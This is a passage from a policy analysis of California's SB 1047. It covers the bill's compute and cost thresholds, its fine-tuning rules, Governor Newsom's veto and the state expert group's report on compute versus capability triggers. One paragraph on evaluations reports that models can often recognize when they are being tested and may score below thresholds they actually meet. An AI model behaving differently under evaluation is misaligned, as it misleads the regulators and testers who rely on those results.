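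Money raised is a poor guide to whether a company would be covered, though. The test counted only the cost of the compute used to train one model, so a start-up could raise $300 million, spend it on staff, experiments and three $60 million models, and never come under the law. A start-up that spent more than $100 million on compute to train one model would be covered, but it would be hard to describe as one of the small companies Wiener had promised to leave alone.

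The firm also predicted that falling hardware costs would soon bring many start-ups under the law. This would have been a good objection to a fixed compute threshold, which becomes cheaper to reach every year. It is backwards for a cost floor, because a company must still spend $100 million however cheap each operation becomes.

Other opponents cared less about who the bill covered than about how it would affect large open models. In its *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047*, Context Fund, whose founder had campaigned against the bill, acknowledged the $100 million threshold but thought that little else had changed. It argued that developers would still struggle to release large open-source models in California because they had to prevent other people from making harmful modifications. The trade association CCIA (2024) and its allies similarly complained in late August that the amendments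 still left developers liable for harm from models that others had built on theirs.

The cost floor could not have resolved this objection. A start-up that builds products on a free model from Meta could lose out if the law led Meta to stop releasing such models, even if the start-up was not covered itself. The original developer of a very large open model would almost certainly spend more than $100 million, so the floor would not exempt it.

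In Fortune (2024), the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that some proposals for regulating AI were sensible but SB 1047 was not one of them. Wiener called it a "light touch, basic safety bill". The narrower bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the California Legislature's record. Only one senator had voted against the bill in May, so narrowing the definition had not restored its earlier level of support.

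### When a fine-tuned model became a new covered model

Andreessen Horowitz was at least right that Wiener left out fine-tuning when he claimed the bill covered only models costing over $100 million. At the time, the bill had a separate test for fine-tuning, with no dollar amount.

The test determined who was responsible for a model after someone else had changed it. To apply the 25% rule of 5 June, a company needed to know how much compute the original developer had used, so the bill required that developer to provide enough information for the calculation.

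On 20 June, a fixed threshold for fine-tuning replaced the one set at 25 percent of the original model's training compute. Under the new rule, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model and became its developer. For an original model trained with 10^26 operations, the old threshold would have been 2.5 × 10^25, close to the new one. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, it would have been 2.5 × 10^26, more than eight times the new one. The fixed threshold was easier to apply, but as original models grew, responsibility would pass to the fine-tuner after proportionally less computation.

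The Assembly committee had a different reason to doubt that 3 × 10^25 was the right figure. The original developer remained responsible for models that others had fine-tuned with less compute than that, and much smaller changes can alter a model's behavior. The committee cited OpenAI's statement that behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which it put at roughly 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many, according to leaked and possibly unreliable specifications. The committee questioned whether any developer could guarantee its model's safety against everything others might do below the threshold. It proposed letting a regulator revise the figure once there was better evidence, rather than choosing another number itself.

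A run of 3 × 10^25 operations takes about 21 million GPU-hours at the speed used above, which costs $42 million at $2 an hour. That is far more than most start-ups can afford but well below $100 million, and without a dollar floor the cost of a covered run would fall each year.

Andreessen Horowitz overstated its case in two other ways. It counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4. But that threshold applied to fine-tuning a covered model, and these models had been trained from scratch. The firm also claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way, but the bill placed its safety duties on developers, and making small changes did not make someone a developer.

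The August amendments added a $10 million floor for fine-tuning. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary from the co-sponsor Center for AI Safety Action Fund, described it as a permanent protection for open-source developers. He also explained that a company would count only its own fine-tuning toward the floor. This mattered because a company that downloads an open model may not know how much fine-tuning others have already done.

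At 2024 prices, the $10 million floor had no effect because 3 × 10^25 operations already cost several times that. It would become the stricter test only if prices fell below about $0.48 per GPU-hour. The floor mainly served to limit the regulator, which could otherwise have lowered the compute threshold far enough to cover modest fine-tuning.

The new floor also seems to have introduced a drafting mistake. Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a fine-tuned copy counted as a "covered model derivative" if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations *and* cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded the most common kind of copy, such as one fine-tuned for $50,000, so the original developer's duty to guard against dangerous derivatives would not have covered it. The sponsors probably meant to include such copies, since the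 *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model.

### Who could change the numbers

The Assembly committee expected the compute threshold of 10^26 operations to go out of date but did not know in which direction. It estimated that the most advanced models of June 2024 used roughly a tenth of that amount. Better data and designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, and the European Union had already chosen that figure for its own law. Models trained with 10^26 operations might also turn out to be harmless, and testing them would then waste effort when other models used a thousand times as much compute.

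The 20 June amendments therefore allowed the Frontier Model Division to reset the compute thresholds for training and fine-tuning from 2027. Critics already disliked giving a single office so much power over the industry. In August Wiener dropped the Division in response to complaints about bureaucracy and gave the power to reset the thresholds to the existing Government Operations Agency. A Board of Frontier Models, which grew from five members to nine, would have to approve the agency's regulations. The board would include a member from the AI industry, one from the open-source community, and experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety.

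The agency had to update the thresholds by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. If it missed the first deadline, the original thresholds would remain in force until it acted. The bill required the thresholds to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and accepted standards, although Andreessen Horowitz had complained that it placed no guardrails on the agency's power to change them. The agency also had to consider federal thresholds, comments from interested groups, and how much compute had gone into covered models that were reasonably likely to cause critical harm.

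That last factor still let evidence about capability influence who was covered. If tests showed that models trained with a certain amount of compute were dangerous, the agency could use the result to choose a new threshold. This was slower than the equivalent-capability clause, which would have applied to each new model automatically, but it would have given developers a definite figure to plan around. The factor referred only to models already covered, so evidence that a smaller model was dangerous would have had to reach the agency through the scientific literature or public comments.

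The wording of the standard also changed over the summer. In June the thresholds had to capture models posing the "greatest risk" of critical harm, which suggests a small group that ranks above other models. By August the phrase was "significant risk", which could apply to many models if enough were dangerous.

The agency could have done little to widen the law, because it could not change either dollar amount. If it set the compute threshold at *c*, the effective threshold would be the larger of *c* and the number of operations that $100 million could buy. At $2 per GPU-hour, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so the agency could have lowered the effective threshold by at most 28%. At $1 per GPU-hour, it could not have lowered the effective threshold at all, although it could still have raised it as far as the evidence justified.

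For example, the agency could not have matched the European figure of 10^25 operations. A run of that size costs about $14 million at $2 per GPU-hour, and rental prices would have had to rise above $14 an hour before it cost $100 million. The committee had said that one reason to make the threshold adjustable was that a model of that size might be dangerous, yet the adjustment could not have covered such a model. The committee did write that the legislature might have to change the cost threshold itself if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and such models proved dangerous.

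This restriction was deliberate. The committee's analysis cited the fixed dollar amount as evidence that the bill's requirements were not onerous, and Calvin emphasized that no agency could change the fine-tuning floor. Because only lawmakers could lower the floor, start-ups that distrusted a future regulator could still rely on it.

The bill would also have adjusted the floor for inflation every year from 1 January 2026, using California's consumer price index and rounding to the nearest $100. At 3% inflation, $100 million would become about $116 million after five adjustments. This makes sense for a threshold meant to track the size of a company's budget, but consumer prices usually rise while the price of compute falls. If the price of an operation fell by 30% a year, a fixed $100 million would buy 43% more compute each year, and a sum adjusted for 3% inflation would buy 47% more. Most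 of the growth in the amount of compute needed to reach the floor would therefore have come from cheaper compute.

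## Why did Governor Newsom fault SB 1047 for targeting large models?

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom (2024) argued that a model's cost and size are poor measures of its danger. SB 1047 used both to decide which models it covered, so he thought it would miss dangerous small models and burden harmless uses of large ones. The drafters had removed smaller models from the bill that June, partly to reassure start-ups.

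### The argument in the veto message

Newsom objected that SB 1047 used a threshold of cost and computation instead of evaluating "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He argued that "smaller, specialized models" might be as dangerous as the models the bill covered, or more so, and that a law limited to the largest models could therefore give the public "a false sense of security".

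He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. It therefore applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. For example, a small model might help run an electrical grid while a large one answers customer-service questions.

Newsom wanted any law to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He didn't define the phrase, which presumably means a study of how those capabilities are developing. He agreed with Senator Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he thought the state might have to act without Congress.

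In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had criticized the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". A report by the legal news service JURIST, *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), also includes both criticisms, with "over-breadth" in the headline and "insufficiently broad" in the first sentence. The two criticisms are compatible, because an inaccurate trigger can both miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones. But Newsom gave no example of a dangerous small model and did not estimate how often either error would occur.

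### How the argument fits the bill's history

Until June, SB 1047 had an equivalent-capability clause to cover capable smaller models and a limited duty exemption to spare harmless large ones. The May text was therefore closer to what Newsom said he wanted than the bill he vetoed was.

However, the clause would have addressed only part of his objection, because it relied on a model's general performance and he was writing about specialized models. A small model trained on genetic sequences might help someone design a pathogen but still do badly on tests of mathematics, law and programming. SB 1047 did not include a lower threshold for such models like the one in President Biden's executive order.

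Newsom also called for adaptability but did not mention that a state agency could have reset the compute thresholds. His criticism still had some merit, because the cost floor would have excluded small models whatever compute threshold the agency set.

Newsom's claim that the bill could create a false sense of security is the weakest part of his veto message. The veto left all models, large and small, without the bill's duties. A partial law is worse than none only if people relax other precautions because of it, and Newsom offered no evidence that they would. California could also have started with the largest models and extended the law later, as one critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* pointed out.

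Newsom's remark about "basic functions" is also misleading. The bill placed safety duties on a model's developer, however the model was later used, so a shop that used a large model to answer customers' questions would have had no such duties. A developer selling a large model only for customer service would have had the same duties as any other large-model developer, but that is easier to defend if the model is general-purpose, because someone else can put it to a different use.

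### A capability test, a use-based test or neither?

The phrase "actual risks" and the concern about small but dangerous models suggest a capability-based trigger. The list of high-risk environments, critical decisions and sensitive data suggests a use-based trigger, in which coverage depends on how someone uses a model.

Most commentators thought Newsom wanted a law based on how AI is used. The National Law Review's *Governor Newsom Vetoes California AI Safety Bill and Announces New AI Initiatives* (2024) describes his concern as the bill's failure to separate low-risk from high-risk applications. Opponents had asked for something similar. In a joint letter that August, the trade association NetChoice (2024) and its allies wrote that the bill's fundamental problem was that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". Newsom's message also praised the narrower AI bills he had signed,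 many of which dealt with particular uses such as deepfakes.

Supporters of SB 1047 replied that use-based rules cannot prevent the disasters the bill was meant to prevent. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which Scott Alexander wrote drawing on anonymous supporters of the bill, gives the example of al-Qaeda fine-tuning a Meta model for terrorism. A use-based law would place the safety duties on al-Qaeda, which would ignore them. Mowshowitz adds that once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can take them back.

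This argument is convincing for deliberate attacks, but less so for accidents at legitimate businesses. A regulator can identify, inspect and fine a power company that lets a model control its equipment, whatever the model's size. Adding use-based rules to SB 1047 could therefore have been sensible, but replacing the bill with them would have been a poor way to stop people from building weapons.

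Some people who were not campaigning for SB 1047 also worried about this reading. Dean Ball, who had criticized the bill since February, pointed out that companies seeking state contracts in California already had to document all their uses of generative AI, and feared such paperwork would spread. The economist Samuel Hammond thought Newsom wanted a law covering "all" AI models, and predicted opponents would regret rejecting the narrow one. Mowshowitz, who quotes both, thought the small firms and academics SB 1047 had exempted would suffer most.

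Another commentator he quotes, Ashwinee Panda, called the message "remarkably prescient" about small models. Panda expected dangerous capabilities to appear in them as more developers learned knowledge distillation, which trains a smaller model using a larger one or its outputs so that it gains abilities. That supports Newsom's premise that small models can be dangerous, but it doesn't show which trigger he wanted.

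Newsom proposed neither test in his veto message. He listed features of risky deployments but did not say they should determine who is covered. He named capabilities as something to study, but suggested no benchmark, passing score or evaluator. The study he asked for could just as well have led to a better compute threshold.

He also did not address the fact that nobody knows a model's actual risks until someone has tested it. SB 1047 would have required developers to test the largest models to find those risks. A law triggered by actual risk would have to require some testing of models before anyone knew whether the law covered them.

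### Other explanations for the veto

Many supporters did not believe that Newsom had vetoed the bill because it was too narrow. Alexander wrote that the constituency for rejecting it on that ground was "zero", a slight exaggeration. In a letter to the speaker of the California Assembly, the members of Congress Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) worried that a law covering only a few major firms would let those firms influence the regulator, and they wanted small firms to be able to comply with the same requirements. However, they were concerned about competition and did not claim that small models were dangerous.

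Newsom's own conduct is better evidence. He did not ask the legislature to widen SB 1047 before it passed. KQED's *California Blinks* reports Wiener saying that the governor's office never engaged with Wiener's office while the bill was being written. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. He could consistently have accepted a less accurate threshold in SB 53 because its duties are lighter, but he evidently did not think that a law limited to large models was unacceptable in itself.

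Newsom's promise to regulate AI was more sincere than some supporters expected. He signed SB 53 and, in September 2026, ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

**Newsom may have faulted the bill because he feared harming California's AI industry.** This explanation has the strongest support because he gave it himself. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) quotes him as saying on 17 September, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024) reports that he expected a chilling effect, "particularly in the open source community". Twelve days before he faulted the bill for leaving out smaller models, he was worried that it would discourage too many developers.

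In an August letter published by House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from California, as Meta had recently withheld some from Europe. Incorporating elsewhere would not have exempted them from the bill, because it applied to any developer doing business in the state, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* explains. Companies could have avoided the bill by withholding their models, but they would have lost a large market.

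On the day of Newsom's remarks, the bill's chances on the prediction market Polymarket fell from 46% to 20%. Mowshowitz found no substantial movement in the shares of large technology companies that day or when trading resumed after the veto. This suggests that investors did not expect the bill to do much damage to companies such as Nvidia, but it is weak evidence about start-ups, which have no publicly traded shares.

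Newsom faced industry pressure over the bill, which Meta, Google and OpenAI all opposed. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 on state lobbying in the first half of 2024, though this also covered dozens of other policies. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall, including the investor Ron Conway, who also fought SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of the governor, as a lobbyist, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*.

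This evidence shows that opponents had access to Newsom and that he had reasons to listen, but not that they changed his mind. The industry was also divided, since Elon Musk supported the bill and Anthropic came close to endorsing it. Newsom did not always side with technology companies, either. The same year, he signed a bill restricting addictive social media feeds for children over the objections of NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, which both opposed SB 1047.

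The influence of political donations is hard to separate from economic policy. In White and Korte's Politico story *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), the investor Kim-Mai Cutler noted that the industry drives the largest swings in California's income tax revenue. Even a governor who had never taken a donation from the industry would have had to consider that.

Eight House Democrats from California urged Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill. They wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo complained of a "lack of evidentiary basis". Newsom's veto message has similar language about a technology "still in its infancy" and the need for "empirical evidence and science".

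The resemblance makes some influence plausible, though these arguments were common by then. Newsom also rejected the members' view that California should leave the matter to Congress. Former House speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill too, and White and Korte report that many saw her opposition as an effort to weaken Wiener, her daughter's likely rival for Pelosi's seat. That may explain Pelosi's position, but it is poor evidence of Newsom's motives. Her praise for the veto also did not match his reasoning. She thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", but the bill did not cover them, and a law without a size threshold might.

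**Presidential ambition** is the explanation with the least evidence. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, told Politico that angering technology donors is frightening for anyone considering a run for president. She was describing an incentive, and Newsom also had an incentive to sign the bill. In a poll whose wording the AI Policy Institute had worked out with Ball, an opponent of the bill, 62% supported SB 1047 and 25% opposed it. But few voters were likely to base their vote on this issue, while donors and companies cared about it a great deal.

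Newsom may have been unsure about the bill. The political scientist Thad Kousser suggested to KQED that officials who could not judge its technical effects might see a veto as safer when so many in the industry were warning against the bill. Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that a decision on such a bill depends on "who the last person on the call was". If he meant it, he had no settled view about compute thresholds to express in his veto message.

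### The expert group

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three academics to help California develop "workable guardrails": Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) describes their task as producing the "trajectory analysis" he had found missing from SB 1047.

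Supporters of the bill distrusted the choice of Li, who had publicly opposed it and founded an AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Teri Olle, whose organization co-sponsored SB 1047, called it "ironic" to put outspoken opponents in charge of designing safeguards. Li answered that if start-up and university leaders had a conflict of interest, so did leaders of large technology companies, who had long had the biggest say in technology policy.

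By December the three were leading the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (*Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2024). Newsom had asked for an analysis of frontier models, so the group studied the most advanced systems rather than the small, specialized ones he had accused SB 1047 of overlooking. It published a draft report in March 2025, and Wiener told CalMatters that he was considering which of its recommendations to include in SB 53.

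## What did California's expert working group conclude about compute thresholds?

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models concluded that lawmakers should not rely on training compute alone to decide whom a law covers. It accepted compute as an easy first filter for finding developers that may deserve closer scrutiny. It considered tests of what a model can do promising, but it didn't settle which tests lawmakers should rely on or propose its own criteria for coverage.

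The group's leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, released a draft for public comment on 18 March 2025, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025). The final version, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), came out on 17 June, with Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment as lead writers. Congress was then considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and Newsom's office presented the report alongside the proposed moratorium in *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025).

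Most of the final report concerns transparency, outside testing, whistleblowers and incident reporting. The group took no position on any particular bill. The report's chapter on "scoping", or deciding whom a rule applies to, is about four pages long.

### Four kinds of threshold

Bommasani and colleagues point out that legislators in many fields use thresholds to decide whom a rule covers. Some thresholds spare small businesses. For example, a federal labor law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping. Other thresholds focus on a few large organizations, such as US banks with at least $250 billion in assets.

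Any threshold is partly arbitrary. A bank with $251 billion in assets is hardly riskier than one with $249 billion, and assets only roughly measure the damage a bank's failure would do. The working group still considered thresholds necessary and sorted them by what they measure.

| What the threshold measures | Example for AI | Example from another field | The group's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
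| The developer | Number of employees | Businesses with ten or fewer employees need not keep some workplace injury logs | Generally undesirable |
| The cost of the model | Cost of the computing used to develop it | Plants that could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year need a permit | Compute may work as a first filter, but not alone |
| The model itself | Score on a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | Promising, but it is unclear which evaluations to trust |
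| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | The EU scrutinizes online platforms with 45 million monthly users more closely | Promising, but developers may not know the figures |

The group put compute and dollars in the same category because both measure the resources that go into a model. SB 1047's final text used both, but the chapter describes only the $100 million test. It also leaves out the equivalent-capability clause, California's one attempt to cover models based on their capabilities. Leaving it out was a missed opportunity, since the clause had already shown how hard it is to apply a benchmark test when the law doesn't name the benchmarks.

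The impact category covers how people use a model as well as how many use it. The group mentions systems that affect people's chances in employment, education, housing, health and criminal justice. The category therefore addresses Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. However, a user count could not have triggered that bill's earliest duties, which began before the model had any users.

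A test of the product itself, like the lead limit, depends heavily on an agreed method of measurement. Two competent laboratories that test the same toy should get nearly the same figure, but AI evaluations are less consistent. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, cited an example in its comments on the draft. When the research organization Epoch AI tested OpenAI's o3-mini on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, its result differed substantially from the one OpenAI had obtained. If a law had set its threshold between the two scores, whether it covered the model would have depended on who ran the test.

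### Matching the threshold to the duty

The group mainly advised lawmakers to start from the purpose of the rule. Lawmakers who want to help start-ups could exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. To discourage people from misusing a dangerous ability, they could classify models by their results on tests for that ability. If they worry about large-scale disruption to society, they could look at how widely a model has spread. A law with several purposes might therefore need several thresholds.

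By the working group's advice, SB 1047 used the wrong kind of threshold for both of its aims. The bill was meant to prevent mass-casualty attacks, which suggests a capability test, and its cost floor was meant to reassure small developers, which suggests a test of company size. However, the drafters had practical reasons for their choice, and the group accepted that practical concerns, three of which it highlighted, could outweigh the ideal match between threshold and aim.

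One factor the group considered is when a developer can find out whether it meets a threshold, which the group called "determination time". A developer can estimate compute before training but learns about the model's impact only after release. Knowing early gives the developer more time to prepare. Some duties also make no sense if the developer finds out late. The group's example is a rule about how to handle training data, which a developer can hardly follow if it learns after release that the rule applied.

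The choice of threshold therefore depends on the duty. Test results can trigger a duty to add safeguards before release, but they come too late to trigger a duty to secure a model's weights during training. SB 1047's equivalent-capability clause would have depended on forecasts for the same reason.

Lawmakers also need a quantity that people can measure in an agreed way. Otherwise the law may stall while everyone argues about the method.

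The remaining concern is whether anyone besides the developer can check if it meets a threshold. The group cites research by Wright and colleagues on an earlier AI law in New York, which let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them. The researchers called the result "null compliance", in which a company does nothing and outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law or isn't covered by it. SB 1047 carried a similar risk because it let developers estimate their own computing costs.

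These three considerations don't all favor the same threshold. Compute does best on timing, but outsiders can check evaluations more easily, especially when the developer owns its data center and no cloud company can see how much compute it uses. The group did not rank the considerations, so a legislature would have to decide which matters most for each duty.

### The case against company size

Bommasani and colleagues argue that thresholds based on general properties of a company could miss small companies with powerful models, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might look small by some conventional measures, such as head count. The thresholds could also cover huge companies in other industries that are only trying out AI.

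This is a good argument against counting employees but a weaker one against other measures of size. Spending on computing, for example, can distinguish a leading AI developer with a modest staff from a supermarket chain that is experimenting with chatbots and spends far less. The group limited its warning to "customary" measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, which leaves room for a test based on what a company spends on developing AI.

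A test of company size also does less harm when a law combines it with a compute test. The law would then not cover the supermarket chain, which would fall below the compute threshold. But the small developer with a dangerous model could meet that threshold and still be exempt because of its size. The group objected to treating size as a sign of risk, though it had suggested exempting small businesses where the purpose is to help start-ups.

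An exemption based on head count would have been an obvious way to help companies like Li's own AI start-up, which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* values at $1 billion. Her group advised against relying on one, which doesn't fit well with the suspicion that she would use the group to protect such companies.

### Why compute should not be used alone

The group credited compute with three strengths: developers have fairly authoritative methods for measuring it, they can estimate it in advance, and outsiders can sometimes verify it. For the methods, the group cites the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025), which proposes seven principles for counting. The need for seven principles suggests that counting compute is less straightforward than a single number in a statute implies.

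The working group listed more weaknesses than strengths. For example, models that handle different kinds of data, such as text and images, need very different amounts of compute, so a single threshold will not suit them all.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date. The group cites an estimate from the *International AI Safety Report* that the compute used to train leading models grows about fourfold each year. In June 2024, the California Assembly's privacy committee estimated that leading models were trained with roughly 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 10^26 threshold. At fourfold growth, they would reach the threshold in about 20 months, or early 2026. The threshold can therefore cover more models over time and, because training methods also improve, still miss capable models trained with less compute.

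Compute is also a limited guide to risk because it doesn't reflect what happens after training. Two models trained with the same number of operations could have very different effects if one stays inside a laboratory and the other has millions of users.

Two of the group's reasons had become more important since the veto. Developers had begun to improve models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 through inference scaling, which means using more computing power while the model works on an answer. This can make a model more capable without increasing its training compute, and a threshold like SB 1047's counts only training compute.

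The other reason is that training compute has become harder to count. A developer using knowledge distillation might spend 10^24 operations training a small model on the outputs of a larger one that took 10^26. The small model is at 1% of a 10^26 threshold if the law counts only its own training compute, and at 101% if the law also counts the larger model's. Developers that train on large amounts of computer-generated data face the same question, because generating the data also takes compute.

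The working group concluded that compute thresholds, if lawmakers use them at all, may work best as an initial filter. The group cited four sources for this conclusion, including Sara Hooker's 2024 paper on the limitations of compute thresholds and Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024).

Heim and Koessler view compute more favorably than the working group does. They call it currently the most suitable way to identify general-purpose models that deserve oversight. In their view, a law could use compute alone to determine which developers must report to the government or test their models, but not which safeguards those developers must adopt to reduce risks.

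The group wrote that compute "should not be used alone" but did not specify whether this applied to every duty or just to the demanding ones. This leaves room for disagreement about laws that impose light duties. If a compute test triggers only a duty to publish documents, supporters could quote the chapter to defend the whole law as an initial filter. Critics could quote it to argue that a filter should lead to a second stage, which the law lacks.

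The group also wrote that compute may be the most attractive option among cost measures, because dataset size and monetary cost are harder to compare between developers. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), from the law firm Covington & Burling, reports that compute may be the "most attractive option" for policymakers. This makes the endorsement sound broader than it was, because the group had compared compute with other measures of cost, not with capability tests. The difficulty of comparing monetary cost does count against SB 1047's $100 million cost floor.

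### Comments on the draft

More than 60 people and organizations commented on the draft. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of the comments. According to the group's summary, everyone who discussed compute thresholds acknowledged that they have significant flaws, but some considered thresholds useful and necessary, while others wanted the report to dismiss them more strongly. Many stressed that thresholds have to change over time.

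The final version moved closer to the critics of compute thresholds. The group made a stronger case against using compute alone, put more emphasis on updating thresholds, and added points about distillation, training efficiency and models modified by other developers. In The Verge, *California is trying to regulate its AI giants* (Field, 2025) described this as "a harder line". The change was more in emphasis than in position, since the draft had already discussed combining compute with other measures.

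Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, gave the most detailed comments on scoping in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. They agreed that compute combined with other measures was better than a test of company size. They warned that any threshold would become obsolete by default, and that legislators tend to leave out a way to update it unless someone insists.

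The working group's example was SB 1047, which it thought had no provision for updating except an inflation adjustment. This overlooks the state agency's power to reset the compute thresholds, but the example still supports the group's argument because the cost floor left the agency little room to widen the bill's coverage.

Arnold and Bernardo also explained how to make threshold updates acceptable to people who fear regulatory overreach. The legislature could write a purpose clause that limits future changes, for instance to the most advanced models or to those that substantially increase a named risk. It could also set a timetable for reviews, give the job to a competent agency and require public notice. The final report advises lawmakers to make sure they can change both the threshold values and the metrics, but its chapter on scoping doesn't include these safeguards.

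They suggested four more criteria for judging a threshold: how closely it tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how clearly companies can tell whether they are covered, and how well it adapts. They rated compute highly on clarity and resistance to evasion, and lowest on adaptability. They also thought it correlated strongly with advanced capabilities, but tracked risk less closely than capability tests would. The final version kept only its original three criteria, which mostly concern how easy a threshold is to administer. It addresses how closely a threshold tracks risk only through its general advice to match the threshold to its purpose.

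The AI Alliance, which had also criticized SB 1047, thought the draft focused too much on the model. Its *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* gives the example of a model that summarizes text. Summarizing a restaurant menu carries little risk, while summarizing a patient's symptoms could carry a lot. The objection is sensible for accidents in ordinary use but, like Newsom's similar complaint, has less force for deliberate attacks.

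Fathom, an organization that promotes private certification of AI developers, reported a concern that new rules would focus too heavily on what models could do at the time and quickly become outdated. People usually make this complaint about compute, but it also applies to capability tests. If a legislature writes today's hardest benchmark into a statute, every new model may pass it two years later.

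### How far the group endorsed capability triggers

Bommasani and colleagues wrote that a capability trigger may be appropriate for preventing misuse, and that thresholds based on risk evaluations are promising for safety policy because they match its aims directly. They did not recommend that California adopt a capability trigger, but urged policymakers to develop the infrastructure that would make these thresholds fully viable.

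The working group supported tests for particular dangers, such as whether a model can help with cyberattacks. The equivalent-capability clause had used general performance instead. The group noted that multiple-choice exams written for humans may be a poor guide to what models can do in practice, which is a reason to distrust that approach.

Developers were already using tests of particular dangers to make decisions. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes capability thresholds as more directly linked to hazards than compute, and easier to measure than numerical estimates of risk. In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The working group thought that such company frameworks, together with testing by the American and British governments' AI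 institutes, might lead to agreement on which evaluations to use.

The Claude Opus 4 decision also shows why a voluntary practice is hard to turn into a legal trigger. Anthropic could act because it was unsure whether the model was dangerous, but a statute would have to specify whether a model counts as dangerous only when tests show that it is, or also when they fail to rule it out. The second rule would cover many more models and would tend to favor developers whose tests produced definite results, even if those tests were poor.

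The group called current evaluation methods "nascent and ad hoc". It also reported new evidence that models can often recognize when they are being tested, so test results may understate the harm they could do in real use. A model that behaves differently during testing could score below a capability threshold that it actually meets.

The Center for Democracy & Technology observed that developers increasingly release small improvements to existing models, each of which may seem too minor to need new documentation. Together, these updates can change a model's abilities considerably. A law with a capability trigger would therefore also have to specify how often developers must retest their models, or a model could gradually pass the threshold without anyone checking.

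None of this is a rule that a legislature could enact. The closest would be a two-stage law, in which developers above a certain amount of compute would have to run specified tests, and those whose models reached a certain level on the tests would have further duties. Arnold and Bernardo had explicitly recommended this pairing, and the group's idea of an initial filter suggests it. But the legislature would still have to choose the amount of compute, the tests, who runs them and the level that counts as dangerous.

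A two-stage law would also leave the objection in Newsom's veto message unresolved. A small, specialized model would fall below the compute threshold, so nobody would have to test it, however dangerous it was. The capability test would only determine which developers above the threshold had the heaviest duties.

The group cited the European Union's AI Act as an example of flexibility. The Act treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk by default, but evidence about capability can also bring a smaller model under the law. The regulator may consider evidence such as benchmark results and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users, and a scientific panel can alert it to risky models that the numerical thresholds miss. The group recommended using a compute threshold as a filter but did not choose between that approach and the Act's.

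The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in July 2025 that SB 53 sought to implement the group's recommendations. The group's advice on transparency was fairly specific, but the bill's drafters had to choose for themselves which criteria would trigger its requirements and at what values.

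## How did SB 53 arrive at 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue?

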